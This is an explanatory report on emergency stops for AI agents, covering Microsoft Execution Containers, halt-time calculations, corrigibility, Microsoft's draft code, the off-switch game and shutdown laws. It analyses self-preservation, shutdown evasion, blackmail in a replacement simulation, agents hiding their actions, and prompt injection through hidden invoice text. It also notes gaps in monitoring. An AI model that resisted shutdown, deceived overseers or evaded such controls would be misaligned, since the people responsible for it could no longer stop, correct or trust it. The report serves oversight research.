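A pause is the better response to a doubtful alarm because a mistake causes only a delay. Pausing is riskier when the alarm is genuine, because the fraudster's hidden text remains in the agent's history and the model will read it again when the agent resumes. Circumstances may also change during the pause. An agent that paused after checking an account balance may resume an hour later and spend money that is no longer there. The harness should therefore make a resumed agent check such facts again, and staff should resume it only once they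 know what caused the alarm.

Blocking an action beforehand is a separate safeguard. For example, a payment system can reject a £5,000 transfer while the agent carries on with everything else. Its main advantage over a brake is that nobody has to notice the attempt for the block to work. But because the agent is still running, the model may respond with ten transfers of £500. A sensible system would treat repeated rejections as a warning sign and pause the agent.

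### Microsoft Execution Containers

On 7 October 2026, three days before Nadella's essay, Microsoft announced the general availability of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that blocks an AI agent, or part of one, from exceeding limits that a developer or an organisation sets. Microsoft wrote that "an agent cannot be its own security authority", which is close to Nadella's argument for separating the model from its controls.

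Most agents run with all the privileges of the person who started them, as Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026), an Italian technology site's guide, points out. An agent that only needs to read one folder can often delete the others. With MXC, a developer writes a policy listing what the agent may use:

- files and folders that it can read, that it can both read and change, or that it can't open at all;
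- network addresses that it can contact, usually with everything else blocked; and
- parts of the user interface, such as the clipboard and the screen.

The application that hosts the agent sends MXC the policy, the type of container and the command to run. MXC checks the request and starts the command inside the container, which enforces the policy. Some containers isolate the command more strongly than others. On Windows 11, the default is a fairly light container around a single process, while an experimental option runs the command in a small virtual machine with hardware isolation. Linux and macOS use other containers through the same interface.

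Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the website's files and read the live server's configuration, but it may not change that configuration. A model might well generate a command to change it anyway, because that can be the quickest way to finish the task. MXC is designed to refuse the command, whatever the model or any plug-in produces, and the agent can't grant itself more access because it doesn't control the policy.

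This deals with a direct change to the server but not a harmful change to the website. The agent has permission to edit the site's files, so if the company publishes new versions automatically, a harmful edit can reach the public without violating the policy. Any container has this limit, because restricting where an agent sends messages is much easier than checking whether they are true. An agent with permission to use email could still send the police a false tip.

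Developers also have to write a policy that is loose enough for the agent to do its job but strict enough for the container to be useful. To help with this, MXC has a permissive audit mode that records what the agent uses, so that the developer can base a policy on the results. Spcnet.it warns that this mode in effect switches off the protection and is suitable only for code that the developer controls.

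Microsoft had released an early preview in June. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) said that containment would prevent an agent's unpredictable behaviour from becoming an uncontrollable risk. But according to Origin's analysis of the preview code, the accompanying notes said that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The product could have matured a lot in four months. General availability means that Microsoft considered it ready for ordinary use, but does not show how well the containers hold against a determined attacker or a very capable model.

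Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was more enthusiastic, saying on stage with Nadella at Microsoft's launch event that MXC would "revolutionize how agents are built and deployed" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*). Huang was praising a partner's product, and his company sells the hardware on which many agents run.

Much of the central management was not yet available in October. Microsoft said that Intune, its service for managing company devices, would soon let administrators set MXC policies. It also planned to use Entra, its identity service, to distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. A company could then stop an agent by canceling its access without affecting the employee's. Another product, Agent 365, would let IT staff manage the containers and monitor the agents on people's computers.

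By late November Microsoft had delivered part of this. At its Ignite conference on 17 November, it presented tools for finding 60 types of agent on Windows computers and restricting those that a company hasn't approved, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026). Nair's *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (2026) reported that the Intune policies were in private preview on 20 November. They cover known agents that work with MXC. In October these included GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code was due to follow.

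Microsoft described no emergency-brake function in the October announcement. The nearest thing in MXC is the "stop" step that Microsoft lists in the life cycle of its longer-lasting containers, between running the work and removing the container. A developer could connect a red button to that command, but the company would still need other ways to detect the problem, cancel the agent's credentials and find its queued actions. Stopping the container also may not stop the whole agent, because MXC can hold either an entire agent or just one of its tools. If it holds only a tool, the harness outside can start the tool again.

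### How many actions come before the halt

Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* warns developers that agents "can act at machine speed". A simple calculation shows what this means for a brake:

actions before a halt = rate × (detection time + decision time + halting time)

Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent takes one action every two seconds. After it starts to go wrong, software takes 5 seconds to raise an alarm, a person takes 120 seconds to decide to halt it, and the halt itself takes 2 seconds. In those 127 seconds, the agent completes about 64 actions. If 100 agents have the same fault and one command halts them all, they complete about 6,350.

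| Illustrative case | Detection | Decision | Halting | Actions by one agent | Actions by 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | 5 seconds | 120 seconds | 2 seconds | About 64 | About 6,350 |
| Software stops the agent automatically | 5 seconds | None | 2 seconds | 3 or 4 | About 350 |
| Software takes ten minutes to raise the alarm, and a person decides | 600 seconds | 120 seconds | 2 seconds | About 361 | About 36,100 |

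With fast detection, the person's two minutes account for 94 per cent of the delay. Cutting the halting time from two seconds to one would prevent only half an action per agent. The company would gain far more by giving the person on duty a clear display and the authority to act. It also needs a single control that stops the whole group. If the person had to spend two minutes on each of the 100 agents in turn, the last would run for more than three hours, and together they would complete about 303,000 actions.

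Removing the person from the decision reduces the total to three or four actions per agent, but even that is too many if one of them can't be undone. Four drafts in a folder do no harm, but money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, and a false tip to the police takes only one message. An irreversible action can be reliably stopped only before it happens, so the harness should hold it until a person approves it.

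Approval takes a lot of staff time if it covers too many actions. The 100 agents take 180,000 actions an hour in total. If one action in a hundred needs approval and each approval takes two minutes, the company needs 60 people doing nothing else. At one action in 10,000, one person could handle each hour's 18 requests in 36 minutes. Companies will therefore have to reserve approval for the few actions that are irreversible and harmful, and make others reversible where they can, for instance by keeping deleted files for 30 days. The reviewer should also see the payment itself, including its amount and recipient, because a compromised model may describe it misleadingly.

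Automatic stops have a different problem, which is false alarms. Suppose the alarm wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, which would be a very good record. The 100 agents would then set off 18 false alarms an hour, or 432 a day if they work around the clock. If there is one genuine problem a day, more than 99 per cent of alarms are false. Shutting down an agent each time would ruin a lot of useful work, and managers would soon make the alarm less sensitive or turn it off. An attacker who learned what triggers the alarm could also set it off to disrupt the company.

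It is better for software to pause the agent at once and for a person to decide what happens next. The agent completes three or four actions, then waits two minutes while the person decides. A false alarm causes a short delay, and the staff time is again about 36 minutes an hour. This arrangement suits office work much better than running a power grid.

A fixed time limit can stop a system without an alarm. A sample MXC request on Spcnet.it sets a 30-second limit, which would hold an agent to 15 actions per run at the illustrative rate of one every two seconds. But the limit would also end every longer task, even those going well, and it doesn't help if the harness immediately starts another run.

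### Where an outside stop fails

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that someone detects the problem. Monitoring of AI agents has known gaps, so a company can't count on an alarm for every harmful action. If nobody notices for eight hours, the single agent in the illustration completes about 14,400 actions before anyone considers stopping it. Harmful actions can also look ordinary. Changing a supplier's bank details is part of the agent's job, and the record of a fraudulent change may look exactly like that of a genuine one. An outside brake can therefore fail even when the model doesn't try to avoid being stopped, as some models may.

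Even a brake that acts in time can leave work half-finished. If someone stops an agent that is moving customer records to a new database and deleting each old record after copying it, neither database will be complete. A customer service team using either one will tell some customers that they have no account. Many databases can treat a group of changes as a unit and cancel them all if the last one fails, but that protection rarely extends across two separate databases, let alone to an email the agent has already sent. Developers can reduce the problem by having the agent copy everything and check the copy before deleting the originals, so that a stop before the deletion leaves the old database intact.

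Stopping an AI system is harder when agents from several companies work together. A retailer's purchasing agent might order 10,000 coats from a manufacturer, whose own agent buys the cloth and books a lorry with a transport firm. If the retailer discovers that its agent should have ordered only 1,000, it can stop that agent at once. The other two companies' agents will continue because their orders appear valid. The retailer can't withdraw those agents' credentials, and the manufacturer may reasonably want payment for the cloth.

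Stopping all three would require a shared way to identify all work that came from the faulty order, and an agreement that each company will suspend that work when another asks. The companies would also have to verify each request, because a competitor could otherwise halt their business with a forged message. Nadella's call for standard containment technologies makes particular sense here, although he does not discuss agents that belong to different companies.

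Open-weight models are harder to stop from outside than closed ones. When companies use a closed model through its developer's service, the developer can halt every agent that depends on that service by refusing further requests. The worldwide withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June depended on this kind of control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer can't switch those copies off. It can withdraw the official download, but people will already have the files and can share them.

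Nadella's proposal includes open-weight models. It works for the copies a company runs itself, but it can't stop a copy that someone else is running. A company can run an open-weight model in a container, limit the model's access and stop it like any other program. The company may even have more control than it would over a closed model, because it can own the hardware.

Smith's second brake, in the cloud, would reach somewhat further. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware that many users rent, so a cloud provider could cut off a dangerous agent running in its data centres. It would first have to work out which customer was running the agent, and that customer could move to another provider or country. Smaller models can run on an ordinary office computer without a cloud provider. A company can defend itself against an agent on a stranger's machine as it would against a human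 hacker, by blocking the connection, cancelling stolen passwords and repairing its own systems, but the agent continues to run.

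## Whether a model will let itself be stopped

An outside brake is easier to rely on if the model does nothing to get around it. The developer of the invoice agent described earlier trained it to finish tasks, and it can't finish this month's payments while it is off. It might therefore schedule a program that restarts it every hour, create a spare access key, or pass the remaining invoices to another agent. These steps would make the agent harder to stop, and it could take them without hating people or fearing death, because they are sensible ways to make sure that suppliers get paid.

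A model can also interfere before anyone tries to stop it. It may leave a change out of its records so that no alarm goes off, or give the person on duty a false but convincing explanation. Calling this "resistance" describes the model's behavior and doesn't imply that it wants to survive.

A cooperative model can help staff find what is still active after they stop it. Once staff cut off its access to the bank, it could list the payments it has scheduled, the keys it has created and the programs it has left running. Staff would still have to check the list against their own records, since a compromised model might leave something out, but they would know where to start.

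### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is researchers' term for a model's disposition to accept correction, interruption and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The essay *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* defines it more narrowly, as an AI's willingness to let its creator modify its preferences. An emergency brake requires only that the model accept interruption. But a company that has stopped a faulty model will usually want to retrain it before using it again, so the model's response to correction matters too.

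According to the essay, researchers thought corrigibility was desirable because developers may get an AI's preferences wrong the first time. They also thought it was unnatural. Suppose an agent's only aim is to sell as many insurance policies as possible, and its developer decides to make it explain the exclusions to customers. The more honest version will sell fewer policies, so an agent that consistently pursued its present aim would try to prevent the change. It would have even more reason to prevent a shutdown, because it would then sell nothing.

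In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues wanted an AI system to do more than tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off. It should also avoid deceiving the people in charge, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve people's control over any new systems it builds. Reporting matters because a brake that nobody has used for a year may no longer work, and the system may be the first to receive the error message.

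Ordinary training may teach models to resist being stopped. In an interview with Wilbin, the researcher Max Harms argued that across almost all training, developers also reward models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. An agent usually earns a reward only if it finishes its task. Harms would train an AI to be corrigible and nothing else, without moral values or even a rule against doing harm, so that no other goal could compete with accepting a shutdown. The obvious objection is that such an AI would serve anyone who gained control of it, including a criminal. Microsoft has made corrigibility one rule among several.

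### Microsoft's draft code for its own models

Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman that builds the company's own models, published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026, almost four weeks before Nadella's essay. The 37-page draft aims to keep "meaningful control" in human hands, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The name comes from Suleyman's essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance. In the Code, Microsoft expects AI to surpass people at most tasks within a decade and calls controlling such systems "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

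Four of the Code's rules bear directly on a brake:

- Stopping: a model must not resist when authorised people interrupt it, correct it, modify it or shut it down.
- Goals: a model must stay within the task it has received, and must not pursue goals that people have not given it.
- Delegation: if a model hands work to another AI system, that system must operate under limits at least as strict and must obey shutdown instructions.
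- Openness: a model must keep its reasoning visible, and must not conceal its actions or use deception to escape oversight.

This summary combines Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) with 杨's *微软 AI 行为准则* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The rules cover most of the ways the invoice agent could evade a stop. Nobody asked the agent to keep itself running, so a program that restarts it breaks the rule on goals. An agent that takes over its invoices must also stop on command. The rules also match most of what Soares and colleagues wanted, although neither source includes a duty to report a broken brake.

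According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, the Code would also count any violation as a failure. An agent that paid every supplier on time but blocked a pause would therefore have failed. This is a good way to counter the incentive that Harms describes, if training really treats violations as failures. But developers can only penalise violations they detect, and a model that gains from undetected ones may learn to hide them.

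Identifying "authorised people" is difficult for a model because it mostly receives text, which doesn't show who typed it. If the model obeys every message that claims to come from the security department, a fraudster can switch off a company's agents by email, but requiring proof may delay a genuine order. The harness should therefore check who is giving the order and halt the agent without going through the model. The Code bars web pages and other outside content from changing the core rules, which helps protect against hidden text, such as in an invoice, that instructs the agent to ignore a stop order.

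Microsoft says it would give up some generality, autonomy or capability for safety and control. 杨 reports that Suleyman also told Axios development could go more slowly if necessary. Neither 杨 nor Gibson reports how much capability Microsoft would give up, or what evidence would make it do so. It might give up something as ordinary as speed. An agent that has to ask before it starts another agent will finish large jobs more slowly, and a company comparing products may prefer a competitor's agent that doesn't ask.

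The Code applies only to Microsoft's own models. Microsoft also hosts models from other developers, whose training Suleyman doesn't control, so many of the agents that Microsoft's customers use would follow different rules or none. Nadella's outside controls are meant for models from any developer.

The public had six weeks to comment, until about 26 October, so the consultation was still open when Smith spoke in Dublin. Suleyman named two open questions: whether AI should respect a user's boundaries, and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state. Neither concerns shutdown, which suggests that Microsoft regarded that rule as largely settled. The company planned to publish a revised version by the end of 2026 and use it to guide model development from 2027. It does not appear to have published the revision by early December. 杨 reports that Microsoft had not used the draft to train its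 existing models, so their behaviour can't yet show whether the Code works.

### The dispute with Anthropic over what to tell a model

Anthropic has a similar document, a constitution for its Claude models, but the two companies disagree about what a model should learn about itself. Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status. Microsoft's Code states that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Two days after releasing the draft, Suleyman said that Anthropic's training could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*).

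The argument for this is plausible. A model that has learned to treat its own welfare as important may also treat a shutdown as an injury, and may have learned from human writing how people respond to injuries. But the invoice agent had a reason to keep running that was unrelated to its welfare, which is that it can't pay anyone while it is off. Teaching it that it isn't conscious would not remove that reason. A developer can also be unsure about a model's moral status and still train it to accept being stopped, as people accept many decisions that go against their interests. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of training produces the more corrigible model, and neither company's document can settle it.

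Microsoft has a stronger case on clarity. The Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's approach at the time because Claude decided how to balance competing principles, which left its intended behaviour unspecified when values conflicted. A flat ban on resisting shutdown leaves less room for such balancing. For an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records, "do not resist" is a much clearer instruction than "weigh the patients' interests against human oversight".

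### The off-switch game

A rule against resistance doesn't give a machine any reason of its own to accept being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2016) looks for such a reason in a simple mathematical model. A machine can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a person, who then either allows the action or switches the machine off. The machine tries to do what the person wants, but it isn't certain what that is.

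Suppose an action would be worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the person always judges correctly, the expected values are:

acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching off = 0

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the person makes no mistakes and deferring has no downside, the machine can never do better by acting alone than by deferring, because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The off switch is useful to the machine because the person's decision contains information that the machine lacks.

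People do make mistakes, though. Suppose the person wrongly blocks 10 per cent of good actions and wrongly allows 10 per cent of bad ones, while the machine is 99 per cent sure that its action is good. The values become:

acting = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7

deferring = 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.1 × (−20) = 8.89

The machine no longer has an incentive to defer to the person. Changing one condition at a time shows that the incentive disappears only when the machine is confident and the person makes errors.

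| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Acting | Switching off | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 10% | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 10% | 9.7 | 0 | 8.89 |

With these payoffs and a 10 per cent error rate, the machine defers when its confidence is between about 18 and 95 per cent. Below that range it switches itself off, and above it acts alone. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but an overconfident machine can bypass the person when deferring would be much better. If its confidence is 99 per cent in cases where it is right only 60 per cent of the time, it will act alone, with a true expected value of −2, compared with 4.6 if it deferred.

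The result depends on several assumptions. The machine must share the person's goal, estimate probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected value. The person must understand the proposed action, and waiting for an answer must have no downside. The shared goal matters most. Suppose the insurance agent gains 10 from every sale, whether or not the policy suits the customer. Deferring to a supervisor who blocks the 40 per cent of sales that are unsuitable cuts its average gain to 6, so it has a reason to avoid the supervisor even if the supervisor is never wrong.

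Developers of frontier models don't write down payoffs like these, and nobody can simply look up how confident a model is that its action is good, so the game can't be used to predict whether a particular model will accept a stop. It is more useful as a warning that models that defer because they are uncertain may defer less as they become more capable and their developers train them to be more decisive. Microsoft's Code is stricter, since it requires a model to accept a stop however confident the model is.

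Outside controls change the game by removing the machine's option to act alone. If a payment system holds every large transfer until a person approves it, the confident machine in the last row of the table has to choose between deferring, worth 8.89, and switching off, worth nothing. It defers, even though it is just as confident as before. This works only if the machine cannot bypass the hold, because it would again gain by making the transfer directly.

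### How models respond to replacement and shutdown

Experiments with actual models have had mixed results. *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) used a simulation that researchers at Anthropic had designed. In it, a model manages a company's email and learns from the messages that an executive intends to replace it and is having an affair. The model can blackmail the executive to avoid being replaced, although nobody has suggested this.

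Gomez ran the simulation with ten models. Without any safeguard, they resorted to blackmail in 38.73 per cent of runs on average. Gomez then borrowed an idea from the management of human employees, who are less likely to harm a company if they can take a grievance to someone they trust. When the models were given, without retraining, an urgent channel for raising concerns with an outside body, with the promise of a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.21 per cent.

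This is good evidence that some harmful behaviour depends on whether a model has an acceptable alternative. But the experiment did not test whether an agent would halt when someone tried to stop it. The channel also gave the models a legitimate way to contest their replacement, whereas an emergency brake has to work at once and without an appeal. A company could offer a review after the stop, but Gomez's figures don't show whether that would have the same effect. The remaining 1.21 per cent also matters at scale, since it is about 12 cases of blackmail in every 1,000 such situations.

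In other experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, even when instructed to allow it. These results and Gomez's come mostly from models from 2025, and newer models may behave better or worse. Newer models may also be better at recognising a simulation, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they behave in real use.

The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from July, when a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg. Suleyman called the incident "a warning shot", a month before Hassabis used almost the same words in Dublin. BNN Bloomberg's report does not describe the agents refusing an order to stop, but when agents hide what they have done, people take longer to give that order.

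### Written rules and outside controls

A written code is weak evidence of how a model will behave, because training may fail to instil it. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against the rules their developers publish, using AI models to judge the answers. It audited 16 models from six developers and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The test measured answers to prompts, so an agent's response to a shutdown could be better or worse.

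Different documents may also lead to similar behaviour. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, written by someone who works on OpenAI's equivalent document, describes a comparison made for a lecture, in which ChatGPT and Claude gave more similar than different answers to the same prompts. One exception was that ChatGPT was willing to make fun of a short, balding professor. The comparison was informal, but it is a reason not to assume that the company with the strictest wording has the most obedient model.

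Controls outside a model don't depend on what it has learned, but they have gaps, and a model that tries to avoid being stopped may look for them. Because a cooperative model leaves those gaps alone, better training reduces the number of failed stops, as do better controls.

Suppose a company needs to stop agents 10,000 times. Its brake fails in 1 per cent of cases when the model cooperates, and more often when the model resists. The table gives the number of failed stops.

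| Brake's success against a resisting model | Models resist in 20% of cases | Models resist in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 480 | 119 |
| 95% | 180 | 104 |

Better training alone reduces the number of failures from 480 to 119, a stronger brake alone reduces it to 180, and the two together reduce it to 104. Of those 104, 99 involve a cooperative model and an ordinary fault, such as a forgotten access key, so the company would then gain most from basic maintenance. The totals don't reflect how serious each failure is. A cooperative agent that misses one stop will probably obey the next, but an agent that evaded the first stop may evade the second as well.

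The illustration shows why a company shouldn't relax its outside controls just because a model has behaved well. A good brake also protects against a mistaken belief about the model. If the company assumed that models resist in 1 per cent of cases and the true figure was 20 per cent, the weaker brake would fail four times as often as expected, while the stronger one would fail less than twice as often.

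Companies could test how a model responds to the brake by halting agents at random during ordinary work, at different points in a task. They could then check whether anything restarts, whether other agents carry on, and whether the agent's account of its unfinished work matches the company's records. Routine stops would be harder for a model to recognise as a test than a story about a cheating executive. They would also show whether the brake still works and give staff practice in using it. Some work would be lost, so it makes sense to begin with tasks that an agent can easily resume.

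Suleyman has promised a more drastic response if a model can't be made safe. In December 2025 he said that Microsoft would stop developing a system with "the potential to run away from us", as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reported. He later told Axios that "if we can’t align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). A company can keep this promise and also follow Nadella's advice to assume that every model is compromised. It can stop developing a model that fails its tests, and still contain one that passes, because the tests may have missed something. But it is hard to decide when Suleyman's promise applies. If a model accepts 9,990 of 10,000 test stops and works around the other ten, Microsoft would need to have decided beforehand whether that counts as aligned,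 because by then it will have spent a great deal of money on the model.

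## Who may order a stop under existing laws and pledges

Suleyman's promise leaves the decision to stop with Microsoft. The customer that runs an AI agent, the cloud company whose computers it runs on, or a government could also have the power to stop it. From December 2027, European law will require some customers to stop a dangerous system. Elsewhere, who may order a stop depends mostly on contracts, voluntary pledges and laws written for other purposes.

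### Four possible holders of the brake

| Holder | What it can halt | What it can see | Why it might hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer running the agent | Its own agents, their credentials and their queued actions | Its own records, including what the agent did in its accounts | The work stops, and an employee has to justify the cost to managers |
| Developer of the model | Every agent that uses the model through the developer's service, or a single account | Requests from many customers, but rarely what happened afterwards in their systems | Lost revenue, broken contracts, and harm to customers whose agents work properly |
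| Cloud company | The rented computers and network connections, including those running open-weight models | Computing use, network traffic and the customer's identity, but usually not the purpose of the work | It can't tell whether a stop is safe, and the customer may sue |
| Government | Usually nothing directly, so it has to order one of the others to act | What companies report and what its own agencies discover | Limits on its legal powers, too few technical staff, and the economic damage |

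The customer can stop an agent most thoroughly. The company whose invoice agent went wrong could halt it, withdraw its credentials and cancel Friday's payments, whereas the model's developer could only refuse the agent's next request. But a customer sees only its own agents. Suppose 2,000 companies use the same model to handle invoices, and a fraudster's hidden text works on ten of them. Each victim would see one odd case, but the developer could notice the same text in all ten and block it for all 2,000 companies, if its contracts let it examine customers' requests.

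Microsoft can be the customer, the developer and the cloud company at once, because it uses agents in its own offices, trains its own models and rents out computers through Azure. That should make a stop quicker, since Microsoft could halt the agent, the model and the machines without waiting for anyone else. It also removes a check, because if all three belong to Microsoft and the agent misbehaves, people outside the company may not know that there is anything to stop. When Microsoft halts another developer's model on Azure, it may be both protecting the public and helping its own competing model.

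The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 is the best example of a government trying to stop an AI system without a law designed for it. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other companies to consider whether they need such checks.

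American customers therefore lost the models under an order that did not apply to them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that they couldn't read the order either, because the government had not published it. Export-control law regulates who may receive a technology, so it is of little use when an agent run by an American company in the United States is damaging an American hospital's records.

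### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Among other things, the people in charge must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint also required a brake, but it did not require the system to stop in a safe state.

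Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the national regulator. This closes the gap in Smith's BBC proposal by requiring the organisation to use the brake that the developer supplies.

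The duty covers only uses the Act classes as high-risk. These include some police work, choosing job applicants and assessing credit, as well as "safety components" in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list would not cover the invoice agent or most agents that break into another company's network.

Even a system that balances an electricity grid may not count as a safety component. The Act's recitals, the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, describe a safety component as something that protects infrastructure but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. A water-pressure monitor fits that description. But a grid may be unable to function without the system that balances it, so the grid's operator could argue that the system isn't a safety component. Regulators and courts may well reject this argument,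 since it would exempt the systems whose failure does the most harm.

The EU postponed these duties before they took effect, so its stop-button requirement was still more than a year away when Smith spoke in Dublin. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as infrastructure and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

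National regulators will also be able to order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous high-risk system by a deadline they set, which may be no more than 15 working days away. That limit is reasonable for a faulty product in a shop, but an agent that takes one action every two seconds would complete about 900,000 actions in those three weeks. Regulators would need to set a far shorter deadline for such an agent, which the Act allows.

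Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the Act's original timetable, these powers have applied since August 2026.

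This power over frontier models is real, but it would work poorly as an emergency brake. The Commission would normally gather documents, evaluate the model and perhaps hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before acting. A recall also can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. And the Act exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when several of the year's incidents began.

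### California's "full shutdown" clause

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty for the largest AI models. The duty would have applied to developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and to those who spent over $10 million substantially retraining such a model. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training as well as the operation of the model and all modified versions under the developer's control.

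Cloud companies would have had a similar duty. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have needed the ability to shut down whatever that customer was using to train or run models. Like Microsoft's licensed data centres, this would have put a second brake in the cloud.

The bill would have let the developer set the conditions for a full shutdown. The developer would have had to describe those conditions in a written safety plan and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. No state agency could have ordered a shutdown, although California's attorney general could have asked a court to intervene.

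Supporters of open-weight models objected that a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. If the law required it anyway, no developer could safely publish its weights. In *Fortune* that August, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might later switch off.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, responded with amendments that limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer", so a developer that published its weights would no longer have to stop copies run by others. This was a fair reply to the complaint that the duty was impossible, but it meant that only users or cloud companies could shut those copies down. Critics could still argue that the bill's other duties, which covered harm from modified versions, would discourage developers from publishing weights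 at all.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. Smith ties the brake to infrastructure for a similar reason. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a shutdown capability. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law may have effects well beyond the state.

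### The promises made in Seoul and Washington

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

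That is a strong promise about whether to build or release a model, but it barely covers stopping a released model partway through a harmful task. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and the commitments contain no penalty for a company that gets this wrong or changes its mind.

The US accord of 29 September 2026 has more to do with daily operations. Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft is not among the signatories that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists. The accord has four layers:

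- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers mentions pausing a model or shutting it down. The first comes closest. Under it, companies are to prevent their models from hacking or from getting into "technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. A company might well need a brake to do that and to fix problems promptly, which the accord also calls for. But the company could decide for itself whether a problem required a stop, a software update or only a note to the board.

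The accord is not legally enforceable and carries no penalties, according to Sunil. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

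On 3 December, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company's brake works. But the accord is still non-binding, so a company that misses the deadline risks only embarrassment.

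European governments have favoured shared responsibility. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in November, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is true of AI risk in general, but in an emergency one party still needs the authority to act without waiting for the others.

### What a legal duty would have to define

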